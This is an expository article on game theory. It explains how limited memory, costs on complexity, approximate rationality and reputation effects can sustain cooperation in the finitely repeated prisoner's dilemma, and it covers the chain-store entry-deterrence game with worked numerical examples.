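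Two computer scientists, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, developed a version of this idea in 1994, which they explain in terms of business cards. Lecture slides in the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* set out the steps:

1. In the first *d* rounds, each player plays a "business card", a string of *d* moves.
2. In the next *d* rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the exchange has caused. Otherwise each would prefer cards with many defections on them.
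3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. Each recites a combination of the two cards. They then return to step 3 and repeat the loop until the game ends.

If either player departs from this pattern, the other defects forever.

Each player draws a card at random, so the opponent cannot know in advance which card it will have to remember. In step 4, the players combine the two cards using the XOR rule, cooperating where the cards agree and defecting where they differ. Both players therefore make the same moves during the recitation, and neither exploits the other. A player who has forgotten the opponent's card cannot copy the opponent's recitation, because moves are simultaneous, and a guess at each character is wrong half the time.

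An example shows why this prevents counting. Suppose that the game lasts 100,000 rounds, each card has ten characters, and each loop consists of 990 rounds of cooperation and ten of recitation. There are 1,024 possible cards. An automaton needs a separate state for each combination of card received and position in the current loop, which comes to about a million states (1,024 × 1,000). To identify the last loop, it would have to distinguish all 100,000 rounds for every card, which would take about 100 million states.

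Suppose the players have only slightly more than the million states they need for honest play. That is ten times the number of rounds, but storing the cards takes nearly all of these states. An automaton would have to drop roughly a hundred other cards to free enough states to count to the end of the game when it meets one particular card. It would gain at most half a point, and only if the opponent drew that card. But roughly one time in ten, it would meet a card it could not recite, fail in the first loop, and lose almost everything it would have earned from the remaining 99,000 rounds.

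The recitation itself lowers the total payoff only slightly. About half of its rounds yield 1 point and the rest yield 0, so a loop yields about 995 of a possible 1,000 points.

The construction is delicate, though, because one misplayed character leads to permanent defection and the lengths of the cards and loops must suit the number of states available. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the result "fragile" because a player with a larger automaton could earn more. The theorem also doesn't explain how real players would arrive at such an elaborate pattern. It is still useful because it proves that having more states of memory than the game has rounds does not by itself rule out cooperation.

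Limits on other kinds of machine have similar effects. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) recounts that Megiddo and Wigderson extended Neyman's result in 1986 to Turing machines of limited size, a more general model of a computer. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that a minimal bound on the players' computational ability is enough to make cooperation possible. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple neural network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each machine can carry out some strategies that the other can't, but cooperation in almost every round is again an equilibrium outcome under suitable limits on complexity.

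### Cooperation is possible but not required

These theorems all show that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that limited players will reach it. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium at every limit on memory, because always defecting requires only one state and neither player can gain by switching to another automaton, however large. The 1982 theorem of Kreps and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because a small chance that a player uses tit-for-tat forces cooperation in every sequential equilibrium of a long enough game.

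Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, generalized the 1985 result and specified the range of possible outcomes. Limited memory restores the folk theorem for long two-player games with a known last round, whether or not the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The main condition is that the smaller automaton is subexponential, meaning its number of states grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of rounds. The larger one can be any size, as in the example where only Row had a limit.

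Steady cooperation is then only one of many possible outcomes, as it is when the players are unsure how long the game will last, and some of the others give both players almost nothing.

### How much memory restores defection

If the automata are large enough, the players can carry out every strategy, and the limit on size no longer matters. In a game of *T* rounds, an automaton might need, for each round before the last, a separate state for every sequence of moves that the opponent could have made so far. There is one such sequence before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3, and so on, which makes 2^(*T* − 1) − 1 states for the first *T* − 1 rounds. The last round requires only a state that cooperates and a state that defects. At least one of these already exists, so at most one more is needed, and 2^(*T* − 1) states are enough for any strategy.

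According to Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that if both players' automata have enough states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Neyman gives a corresponding result for all games. Once the number of states in every automaton exceeds a certain exponential function of the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as those of the unrestricted game.

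The business cards help explain why the boundary lies at exponential size rather than at *T* states. A player with *T* states can count the rounds, but an opponent can fill that memory by requiring the player to remember something else. In a game of *T* rounds, no card can be longer than *T* moves, so there are at most 2^*T* different cards. The opponent therefore cannot fill a memory that is large enough to hold any of these cards and still count the rounds.

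Even these large numbers of states require little memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2^*n* states, so an automaton with a million states needs only about 20 bits. The table compares the memory needed to count the rounds with the memory needed for 2^(*T* − 1) states, which is enough for the players to carry out any strategy.

| Rounds in the game | Bits needed to count the rounds | Bits needed to carry out any strategy |
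|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 999,999 |

In these terms, exponential size means memory that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. One bit per round is enough to record whether the opponent cooperated or defected. Anyone who can write down the opponent's moves and consult the list is therefore past the boundary, as is an AI agent that keeps a transcript of the game. The list takes up about 12 bytes for a hundred rounds and about 125 kilobytes for a million, which is less than an ordinary photograph.

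Neyman's range from *T*^(1/*k*) to *T*^*k* states is much narrower when measured in bits. With *k* = 10 and a million rounds, it runs from 2 bits to about 200. The theorems therefore apply to players whose usable memory is small compared with the history of the game. These may include a simple organism or a firm that follows a crude pricing rule, but seldom a person with a notebook, unless consulting it is difficult or unreliable.

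### When every state has a cost

A player able to use a large automaton might still prefer a small one. Rubinstein studied this possibility in 1986 for an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which fully rational players can cooperate. His players care first about their average payoff, and between two automata with the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states.

Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines familiar ways of cooperating. When two grim-trigger players meet, they cooperate forever and never use their punishing states. Either can drop that state and always cooperate without losing any payoff. But once one player always cooperates, the other does better by always defecting. Tit-for-tat fails in the same way, because two tit-for-tat players never use the hostile state. Rubinstein compares this to how institutions and human abilities decay if nobody uses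 them regularly.

Rubinstein requires each player's automaton to be the best choice at every stage of the game, not only at the start. Under this requirement, the pattern into which play eventually settles cannot include mutual cooperation. Rubinstein first proves that both players must change their moves in the same rounds. If Row switched from cooperating to defecting while Column kept cooperating, Column would be using an extra state only to count rounds, and could drop it and use Row's switch as a signal instead. The repeating pattern must therefore consist either of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or of rounds in which one player exploits the other. In a pattern of the first kind that includes any cooperation, the players have no states reserved for punishment, because they use every state in the normal course of play. An opponent can answer a defection only by jumping to another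 point in the same pattern, and Rubinstein shows that some defection then always benefits the defector.

The players can still do better than mutual defection by taking turns. Rubinstein describes a machine with two states, Take and Give. In Take it defects, and it moves to Give once the other player cooperates. In Give it cooperates for one round and then returns to Take. If one player starts in Take and the other in Give, they alternately exploit each other. In the running example each averages 0.5 per round, half as much as under steady cooperation. The threat to keep defecting requires no extra state, since a player whose opponent does not cooperate stays in Take, which it uses anyway.

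In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) applied the weaker requirement of Nash equilibrium, under which the automaton must be the best choice only when the game begins. Cooperation then becomes possible again if the players first show that they can punish. Each uses a machine that starts in a state called Showoff, where it defects, and moves to a cooperative state only if the other player defects too. A defection in the cooperative state sends it back to Showoff. Two such machines defect in round 1 and cooperate in every later round.

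Neither player can use one fewer state without lowering their payoff. In the running example, a player who always cooperates against this machine keeps it in Showoff and averages −0.5. A player who always defects makes it alternate between its two states and averages 0.75, while a player who follows the pattern averages 1. The equilibrium fails Rubinstein's earlier test because Showoff has no use after round 1, so a player who could change machines then would drop it. The result therefore depends on whether players can discard unused threats mid-game.

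Muhammad and Joseph replace the slight preference for simplicity with an actual price, which a player pays in every round for each state. They calculate how high this price can be before cooperation becomes impossible. The best arrangement has the players open with *N* mutual defections, which serve as a password, and then cooperate. In the running example, this is a Nash equilibrium as long as the price of a state is at most

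(*N* − 0.5) / (*N*(*N* + 1)).

The largest deduction per state at which cooperation survives is 0.25, for *N* = 1 or *N* = 2. With *N* = 1, the machine is the one with the Showoff state. At a deduction of 0.25 per state, its two states take away 0.5 and leave 0.5 from each round of cooperation. Always defecting brings 0.75 and uses one state, so it also leaves 0.5. With these payoffs, taking turns at exploitation also survives deductions of up to 0.25. Under Rubinstein's stricter requirement, any deduction above zero rules out lasting mutual cooperation.

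The result also depends on how complexity is measured. Rubinstein describes the number of states as a fairly naive measure, since it ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states are. Muhammad and Joseph report that Banks and Sundaram included those rules in 1990 and found that only mutual defection remained. But some later theorists who studied which strategies would survive evolution found that small penalties for complexity are compatible with cooperation. In a model by Binmore and Samuelson, such penalties even lead to outcomes that maximize the players' combined payoff.

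Simulation results for the finitely repeated game are similarly mixed. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* evolves a population of automata with a genetic algorithm, which copies successful strategies and varies them at random. The automata defect often at first but converge on cooperation. Cooperation breaks down when the simulation penalizes larger automata, but not when it penalizes frequent switching between states. Cooperating automata seldom switch states, so the switching penalty hardly affects them. The size penalty does, because the threats that protect them take up states even when unused.

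Capping the number of states in a player's strategy can make cooperation possible where unlimited players would defect, because it rules out the strategy of defecting only at the end. Reducing a player's payoff for each state the strategy uses has the opposite effect. It removes the threat of punishment, and so can destroy cooperation that unlimited players could have sustained.

### Players who ignore small gains

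The economist Roy Radner instead relaxed the assumption that players maximize exactly. In his model of the finitely repeated game, players are content with a strategy that is almost the best response to the other's. Rubinstein reports that they can then come close to the payoff from full cooperation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) groups this result with those of Neyman and of Kreps and colleagues, as cases in which agents cooperate because their rationality, memory or information is limited.

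This is an epsilon equilibrium, like that of two grim-trigger players who ignore the half point that a last-round defection would add. In a game of *T* rounds, that gain averages 0.5/*T* per round, or 0.005 over 100 rounds, so the tolerance needed shrinks as the game gets longer.

How long the players can cooperate depends on whether they measure the gain from defecting against the whole game or only the rounds that remain. Players who measure it against the whole game can cooperate to the end. A player who reconsiders with one round left might well defect, because half a point is a large gain for a single round. Suppose that both players reconsider in every round and ignore gains of up to 0.01 per remaining round. With 50 rounds left, half a point comes to exactly 0.01 per round, so they can still cooperate. With fewer rounds left it comes to more, and they defect. They would therefore cooperate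 in the first 951 rounds of a 1,000-round game, but not at all in a 49-round game.

As with limited memory, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Always defecting is an exact best response to an opponent who always defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium when players accept approximate best responses.

### Following one rule throughout the game

A more recent model removes the last-round defection without limiting memory or tolerating small losses. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) considers players who choose a single rule and follow it with the same probability at every point of the game. If the rule is grim trigger, a player can follow it always, never, or 90 percent of the time, but cannot follow it for 99 rounds and abandon it in the hundredth. Seven calls it a simple Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing their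 own probability.

In a game of *H* rounds with the payoffs used here, two players who always follow grim trigger are in such an equilibrium exactly when

*H* − 1 ≥ 2(*a* − 1).

The left side reflects the rounds of cooperation a player would lose by defecting early, and the right side reflects the temptation to defect. With *a* = 1.5, the condition holds for every game of two or more rounds.

In the two-round game, a player who follows grim trigger with probability *x* in each round, against an opponent who always follows it, earns 1 + 2*x* − *x*² on average. That is 2 if the player always follows the rule and 1.99 if the player follows it 90 percent of the time. Cooperating in round 1 and defecting in round 2 would earn 2.5, but lowering *x* to make defection more likely in round 2 also makes it more likely in round 1. If the player defects in round 1, the opponent defects in round 2.

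Cooperation therefore needs far fewer rounds here than in the reputation models, where a two-round game required a one-third chance of tit-for-tat. This result depends on the strong assumption that players can react to an earlier defection but cannot treat the last round differently, even in a two-round game, where they could easily count the rounds. The assumption might fit people who follow a personal principle, or an organization with a standing policy, if they would keep to it even when an exception became profitable.

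The result also depends on which rules the players can use. If they could choose only a fixed probability of cooperating in each round, whatever the other player had done, neither could punish the other for defecting. Defecting every time would again be the best choice, however long the game.

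## The objection that the result depends on which irrationality is assumed

In the 1982 model, Column suspects Row of irrationally playing tit-for-tat, and this suspicion leads to cooperation. Skeptics object that Kreps and colleagues chose tit-for-tat, and that an equally small suspicion of some other strategy would have produced a different outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, if the game is repeated enough times, a small suspicion of a suitably chosen strategy can sustain approximately any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than they could guarantee themselves.

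Take any two-player game, any small positive number ε, and any pair of average payoffs that is feasible and gives each player more than they can secure alone. If the players repeat the game often enough, there is a committed type for each of them such that, when each player is committed with probability ε and otherwise rational, some sequential equilibrium gives average payoffs within ε of that pair.

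Reputation had seemed to narrow the enormous range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in infinitely repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin recover that whole range in finitely repeated games by varying the committed type, however small its probability. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, recalls that their result considerably dampened economists' early enthusiasm for explaining puzzles with a little incomplete information.

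### Choosing the type to fit the outcome

For the prisoner's dilemma, the construction starts with a schedule of moves that yields the desired payoffs. The committed type follows its part of the schedule until either player deviates, then defects forever. Fudenberg and Maskin let either player be committed, but in the running example it is enough that Row might be committed, as in the 1982 model.

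Suppose the schedule is for both players to cooperate in every round, which makes the committed type a grim-trigger player, and let the doubt be 1 percent. As in Rasmusen's example, Column can bet on grim trigger by cooperating until Row defects. With *n* rounds left, this is sure to beat defecting, which brings at most 1.5, if

0.01*n* − 0.99 × 0.5 > 1.5, that is, if *n* is at least 200.

If the schedule instead has Row cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and defect in even-numbered ones, while Column cooperates throughout, Column averages 0.25 per round and Row averages 1.25. Column's calculation changes only in that a committed Row is now worth just 0.25*n* to it, so the threshold rises to 798 remaining rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, Column therefore lets Row exploit it in every second round for the first 9,200 rounds. Column does this despite being 99 percent sure that Row is rational,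 because a rational Row also has good reason to keep up the pattern.

| Strategy that Row has a 1 percent chance of being committed to | Row's payoff per round | Column's payoff per round | Rational players follow the pattern while about this many rounds remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 200 or more |
| Cooperate in odd rounds only, as long as Column always cooperates | 1.25 | 0.25 | 800 or more |
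| Cooperate in every twentieth round only, as long as Column does the same | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4,000 or more |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | Any number |

In the last case the doubt changes nothing. Every type of Row defects in the last round, so backward induction applies as usual.

Fudenberg and Maskin's general theorem shows only that the chosen outcome is one equilibrium among possibly many. In the four cases above, the outcome is the same in every sequential equilibrium of a long enough game, because both players earn 0 after any departure. Assuming the lopsided bargain's committed type therefore predicts that bargain as firmly as assuming tit-for-tat predicts cooperation.

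The 1982 proof also relies on tit-for-tat being the only committed type, because Row then reveals that it is rational if it defects after Column cooperates. But suppose Column also sees a small chance that Row is the type that cooperates only in odd rounds. Row can then cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2 without revealing that it is rational. It may instead acquire a reputation for alternating, which is worth 1.25 per round instead of 1 if Column keeps cooperating.

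In other games, players can sometimes hold each other below any one-round equilibrium payoff, though doing so also hurts the punisher. To reach payoffs that low, Fudenberg and Maskin divide the game into three phases. In the first, any departure from the schedule starts a fixed number of rounds in which each player holds the other to the minimum, and a further departure restarts the count. The middle phase only connects the other two. In the last phase, the committed type punishes until the end if its opponent departed from the pattern during the middle phase, and otherwise plays a one-round equilibrium. The last two phases have a fixed length, so the first takes up nearly all of a long game.

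The construction requires players to conclude that anyone who departs from the pattern in the middle phase is committed. David Kreps objected that rational players seem more likely to depart, because committed ones prefer the pattern. Fudenberg and Maskin respond by giving the committed type a small chance of making any other move in that phase, so that Bayes' rule produces the required belief. This repairs the proof but tailors the committed type still more closely to the result.

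Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that theorists could still use reputation models to argue for or against an equilibrium by looking at the irrationality it requires. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat do better on that test than a strategy of cooperating only in every twentieth round. Another test is whether ordinary preferences could produce the assumed type. *Reputation Without Commitment* replaces committed types with players who have a reputation for certain beliefs about the payoffs of each round. According to the paper, this may fail for some types in a prisoner's dilemma where everybody knows that cooperating is not a dominant choice.

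Schmidt instead criticizes Fudenberg and Maskin for allowing only one very specific kind of craziness at a time. Someone who is unsure about an opponent would normally consider many possibilities. If so, a prediction that holds for a broad range of committed types would answer the objection.

### Aumann and Sorin's attempt to derive cooperation

In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) admire the 1982 theorem but point out that tit-for-tat is "the input to the theorem as well as the output." They wanted a model in which players consider many strategies and cooperation emerges without the theorist having assumed it.

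An earlier calculation had suggested that this might be possible. In 1978, Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, studied an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player remembers only the opponent's last move. A strategy then consists of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight strategies. They removed every strategy that was never better and sometimes worse than another, and repeated this with the remaining strategies until only tit-for-tat was left. But they had no theoretical explanation for the result.

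Aumann and Sorin's theorem concerns a simpler problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Their interests never conflict, but it is still an equilibrium for both to choose B in every round, however often they play, because neither gains by switching alone.

Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows a fixed strategy with bounded recall, meaning one that depends only on a limited number of the opponent's latest moves. If both rational players planned to choose B forever, Row could instead start choosing A in every round. Column would conclude that Row is following a fixed strategy, experiment for a limited number of rounds to find out which one, and discover that the best reply is A. Row would then earn 2 per round for the rest of a long game, so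 choosing B forever is not an equilibrium. Aumann and Sorin prove that pure-strategy equilibria exist in such games and that all of them come close to the best outcome.

The theorem has six conditions, and each one is necessary:

1. The game has common interests, meaning that one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. If each player preferred a different outcome, each could try to force it by imitating a stubborn type. In the battle of the sexes, where both want to coordinate but disagree about where, a rich enough range of types leaves no pure-strategy equilibrium at all.
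2. The players repeat the game. In a single round, neither has time to learn from the other, and both choosing B remains an equilibrium.
3. Each player has some doubt about the other's rationality. Without it, Row's switch to A would not have to change what Column expects, and choosing B forever would survive repetition.
4. The committed types have bounded recall. Otherwise a player may be afraid to experiment.
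5. The possible types include every constant strategy, which makes the same move in every round. If the only committed players anyone could imagine always chose B, Row could not build a reputation for always choosing A.
6. The equilibrium is in pure strategies, so neither player randomizes. If a rational Row sometimes opens with A and sometimes with B, opening with A is no longer strong evidence of commitment. Aumann and Sorin construct a mixed equilibrium for a game in which both players get 1 from one combination of moves and 0 from all others. The players average only about three quarters of a point, because in some cases they waste half of the game.

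### Why long memories can prevent experiments

Aumann and Sorin illustrate the need for bounded recall with a game in which both players always receive the same payoff.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Middle | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row plays Middle** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players choose Middle in every round and earn 2. Row would like to move them to Top and Left, where they would earn 3, and could start playing Top in every round. But Column also thinks Row might be a vindictive type that plays Top until Column plays Left and then plays Bottom forever.

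When Column sees Top, it can stay with Middle and earn 1 per round, or it can try Left. Left earns 3 in the first round, then 3 per round if Row is harmless and nothing if Row is vindictive. In a long game, trying Left is worthwhile only if the chance that Row is vindictive is below about two thirds. If Column thinks that chance is higher, it will stay with Middle until shortly before the end. Row would then earn 1 per round by playing Top instead of the 2 it gets now, so Row never plays Top, and both remain at 2.

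The vindictive type needs only two internal states, so limiting the automaton's size would not exclude it. Theorists first conjectured that such a limit would be enough. The result depends instead on whether the type can hold a grudge. Aumann and Sorin conclude that rational people are less likely to cooperate in a culture where irrational people have long memories.

That conclusion applies to players who have to experiment to reach a better outcome. Grim trigger also punishes a defection forever, but it supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it starts by cooperating, and Column doesn't have to risk triggering the punishment to find that out.

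Aumann and Sorin's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a game of common interests in their sense. Mutual cooperation gives both players 1, but Row would rather have 1.5 while Column gets −0.5. Aumann and Sorin conjecture, "with some trepidation," that games of this kind have no pure-strategy equilibrium once the range of possible types is rich enough. Their work shows that players who want the same thing can reach the best outcome without a hand-picked type, but it does not show this for the prisoner's dilemma.

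### What one long-lived player can guarantee

The best reply to the objection comes from a setting in which only one player has a long-term interest. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once but know the whole history. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed move it would most like to commit to publicly if the opponents then responded in their own interest. If there is any chance that the player is committed to this strategy, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly the payoff from that commitment, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. This holds even if other committed types are possible, including those that Fudenberg and Maskin would choose.

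The payoffs below come from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003). They could describe a shop and its customers, with the shop's payoff listed first.

| | Customer buys the premium product | Customer buys the basic product |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The shop earns one more point from low quality than from high quality, whatever the customer buys. In a single round, customers expect low quality and buy the basic product, so each side gets 1 point. If the shop could commit to high quality, customers would buy the premium product and the shop would get 2 points. A customer prefers the premium product whenever high quality is more likely than not.

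Let μ be the initial probability that the shop is committed to high quality. Suppose that a customer gives high quality a probability of at most π, and the shop then delivers it. By Bayes' rule, the shop's reputation is divided by the probability that the customer gave to high quality, so it grows by a factor of at least 1/π. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the shop always delivers high quality, this can happen at most

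ln μ / ln π

times. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out the proof in these terms.

With μ = 0.01 and π = 0.5, the formula gives 6.64, so at most six customers can doubt the shop enough to buy the basic product. Each such surprise at least doubles the shop's reputation, so six raise it from 1 percent to at least 64 percent, and a seventh would take it above 100 percent, which is impossible. The chain-store formula has the same form, but it gives the length of the final stretch in which deterrence may fail, whereas the six costly rounds here can come at any time.

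A shop with 100 customers can therefore guarantee itself at least 94 × 2 = 188 points by always delivering high quality, compared with 100 points if everyone knew it was rational. A rational shop can always do this, so it cannot earn less in any equilibrium. A smaller doubt hardly weakens the guarantee. If the doubt is one in a million, the shop earns less than 2 points in at most 19 rounds. The customers only have to expect high quality from the shop, and need not become convinced that it is committed.

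*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the theorem's guarantee depends on the long-lived player expecting to play a great many rounds. With only ten customers and six costly rounds, the shop would be guaranteed only 8 points, less than the 10 it could get without a reputation.

### Why the guarantee favors one player

Levine and Fudenberg's bound applies only to the long-lived player's payoff. Customers benefit if the shop builds a reputation for always delivering high quality, but the shop might prefer a different reputation. If it delivers high quality slightly more than half the time, customers will still buy the premium product. The shop then averages about 2.5, while customers average about 1.5 instead of the 3 they would get from a shop that never cheated.

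A reputation for such a mixture is harder to establish, because one sale does not reveal how often the shop cheats. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the theorem to this case. Suppose every kind of commitment is possible and people can statistically identify the long-lived player's strategy from observed outcomes. If that player is very patient, it usually gets neither more nor less than the payoff from its best public commitment.

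In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays only once will defect whatever Row does, so Row's best commitment is to defect as well. The original bound therefore guarantees Row only 0, which Row can secure without any reputation.

A long-lived Column could reward Row for cooperating, but its interest in the future also makes it harder to persuade. Suppose Row keeps making its favorite move, hoping Column will adapt. As Wolitzky explains, Column may suspect that Row would start punishing it as soon as it adapted. Row's past behavior cannot rule this out because Column, like the player who was afraid to try Left, has never tried the response that would show how Row reacts.

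Schmidt shows that the guarantee carries over to a long-lived opponent when Row is sufficiently more patient than Column and the game has conflicting interests, meaning that Row's favorite commitment holds Column to the payoff it can guarantee itself. Column then has nothing more to lose by adapting to the commitment. The prisoner's dilemma has conflicting interests because steady defection holds Column to 0, but steady defection also leaves Row with 0.

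Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, obtain a much stronger result by adding noise. Row sees Column's moves imperfectly, so the noise occasionally triggers each of Row's punishments and rewards, and Column can learn how Row responds to everything. Column thinks Row could be committed to any pure strategy with bounded recall. Defecting is then no longer Row's best commitment, because a strategy such as tit-for-tat can reward Column for cooperating.

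Row can do even better than tit-for-tat. If Column is patient and Row is even more patient, then in every Nash equilibrium Row gets close to the highest payoff that still leaves Column with at least what it could guarantee itself. Celentani and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which exploitation gives the defector 2 and the cooperator −1. With very little noise, Row averages about 1.5 and Column about 0, as if Column always cooperated and Row defected every second time. With the payoffs of the running example, these averages would be about 1.33 and 0.

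A broad range of types can therefore produce a lopsided outcome even when no theorist has picked that outcome. Many types of Row cooperate in this model, but Column still ends up with almost nothing because Row can choose which type to imitate. Readers who find it natural for a player to suspect the other of playing tit-for-tat may still accept the 1982 theorem, but they cannot defend it by saying that a wider range of suspicions would lead to the same result.

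If the two players are equally patient, even a shared goal may not guarantee a good outcome. Wolitzky describes a theorem that Cripps and Thomas proved in 1997 about a game in which both players get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each has a small chance of being committed to B. When that chance is small enough and the players are patient enough, there is a sequential equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. Greater patience makes each player willing to choose B for longer to persuade the other, but it also increases how sure the other must be before choosing B too.

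### Reputations that fade

Conlon asked how long a society would keep believing in committed players who do not exist. The same question arises within a single relationship when people cannot see exactly what the other side does.

Suppose the shop's customers see only reviews. High quality earns a good review 90 percent of the time, and low quality 30 percent. After many good reviews, customers are 99.9 percent sure the shop is committed to high quality. One bad review would lower this only to 99.3 percent, even if they thought an uncommitted shop always cheated. The next customer would still buy the premium product, so a rational shop gains a point by cheating and loses practically nothing.

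Every rational shop in this position is tempted in the same way, and its small deceptions accumulate until customers can tell from the reviews that it is rational. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that nobody can keep a reputation permanently under such conditions unless the behavior would be an equilibrium even if types were known. In the infinitely repeated game, customers almost surely learn eventually that a rational shop is rational, whichever Nash equilibrium is played. From then on, the reputation no longer affects behavior.

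This doesn't contradict the guarantee for patient players, which concerns the average payoff calculated at the start. For a fixed initial doubt, a more patient shop puts more weight on the long period before its reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues instead fix the shop's patience and look at the distant future, so the shop may still do well on average even if customers who arrive late are treated badly.

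The result requires imperfect observation. If customers could see quality directly, one lapse would prove that the shop was not committed, and fear of exposure could keep it honest forever. Players in the 1982 model see every move, so their reputations do not fade in this way. Cripps and colleagues also give conditions under which reputations fade against a long-lived opponent, rather than passing customers, and for committed types with more complicated strategies.

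A reputation can last if something keeps renewing the doubt. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a new player, perhaps a committed one, has a small, constant chance of replacing the old one in each round. Even rare replacements restore the long-run value of a reputation if the player is patient. In another model, by Liu and Skrzypacz, a shop's customers remember only a limited number of past rounds. They trust the shop more the longer it has been since they last remember it exploiting anyone. Once its visible record is clean, the shop exploits them again, and the cycle starts over.

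## How the same small doubt can sustain aggression and deadlock

A small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat supports cooperation because such a player would reward it. If there is instead a small chance that the player enjoys fighting, the same reasoning makes the player's threats believable. Economists used this idea to explain predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its prices to ruin a new competitor. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note that many economists considered the practice irrational because the price cuts hurt the dominant firm too, the competitor knows they are temporary, and others may arrive once prices rise again.

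### The chain-store game

The game theorist Reinhard Selten posed the problem as a game about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town, one potential competitor decides whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If it enters, the chain store either shares the market or fights. In Kreps and Wilson's version (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*, 1982), an entrant gains β if the store shares and loses 1 − β if the store fights, where β is between 0 and 1. The store earns more than 1 point in a market that nobody enters. If β is 0.5 and the store earns 2 points when nobody enters, the payoffs are as follows.

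| | Entrant | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Entrant enters, store shares** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Entrant enters, store fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. By backward induction, the same happens in every earlier town, so the store earns nothing no matter how many towns there are. Selten called this a paradox because it seems sensible to fight a few early entrants as a warning to the rest.

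Kreps and Wilson add a small probability, δ, that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. The competitors cannot tell whether the store is strong. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight, because sharing would prove that it is not strong, and by backward induction every remaining competitor would then enter.

### How much doubt deters entry

An entrant that expects a fight with probability *f* gains β − *f* on average by entering, so it enters only if *f* is below β. Let *p* be the store's reputation for being strong.

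With one market left, only a strong store fights, so *f* equals *p*. The competitor enters if *p* is below β.

Suppose two markets are left, *p* is below β, and the competitor enters. An ordinary store has to randomize, like a rational Row in the four-round prisoner's dilemma. If it always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, and if it never fought, a fight would prove that the store was strong, so an ordinary store would gain by fighting.

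In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly β. At that level the last competitor is indifferent and stays out half the time, which on average repays the 1 point that the fight costs the store. By Bayes' rule, reputation after a fight is *p*/*f*. Setting this equal to β gives *f* = *p*/β, and the competitor stays out if that exceeds β, or

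*p* > β².

Each additional market adds another factor of β. With *n* markets left, the competitor stays out if

*p* > β^*n*.

With β = 0.5 and a doubt of 1 percent, entrants stay out whenever seven or more markets remain, because 1 percent is more than 0.5⁷ (about 0.8 percent) but less than 0.5⁶ (about 1.6 percent).

| Initial doubt | Markets that must remain to deter entry, β = 0.5 | Markets that must remain to deter entry, β = 0.8 |
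|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 11 |
| 1% | 7 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31 |
| One in a million | 20 | 62 |

In a game of 100 markets with β = 0.5 and a 1 percent doubt that the store is ordinary, the first 94 competitors stay out. An ordinary store earns 188 points from them without fighting, compared with 0 if everyone knew it was ordinary. The ninety-fifth competitor enters and faces a 32 percent chance of a fight. If the store shares, all the remaining competitors enter. If it fights, the doubt rises to about 3 percent, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out.

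The store must also care enough about later markets. If an ordinary store values a point in the next market at less than a third of a point now, it shares with the first entrant, because even a permanent monopoly would not make up for the points lost by fighting.

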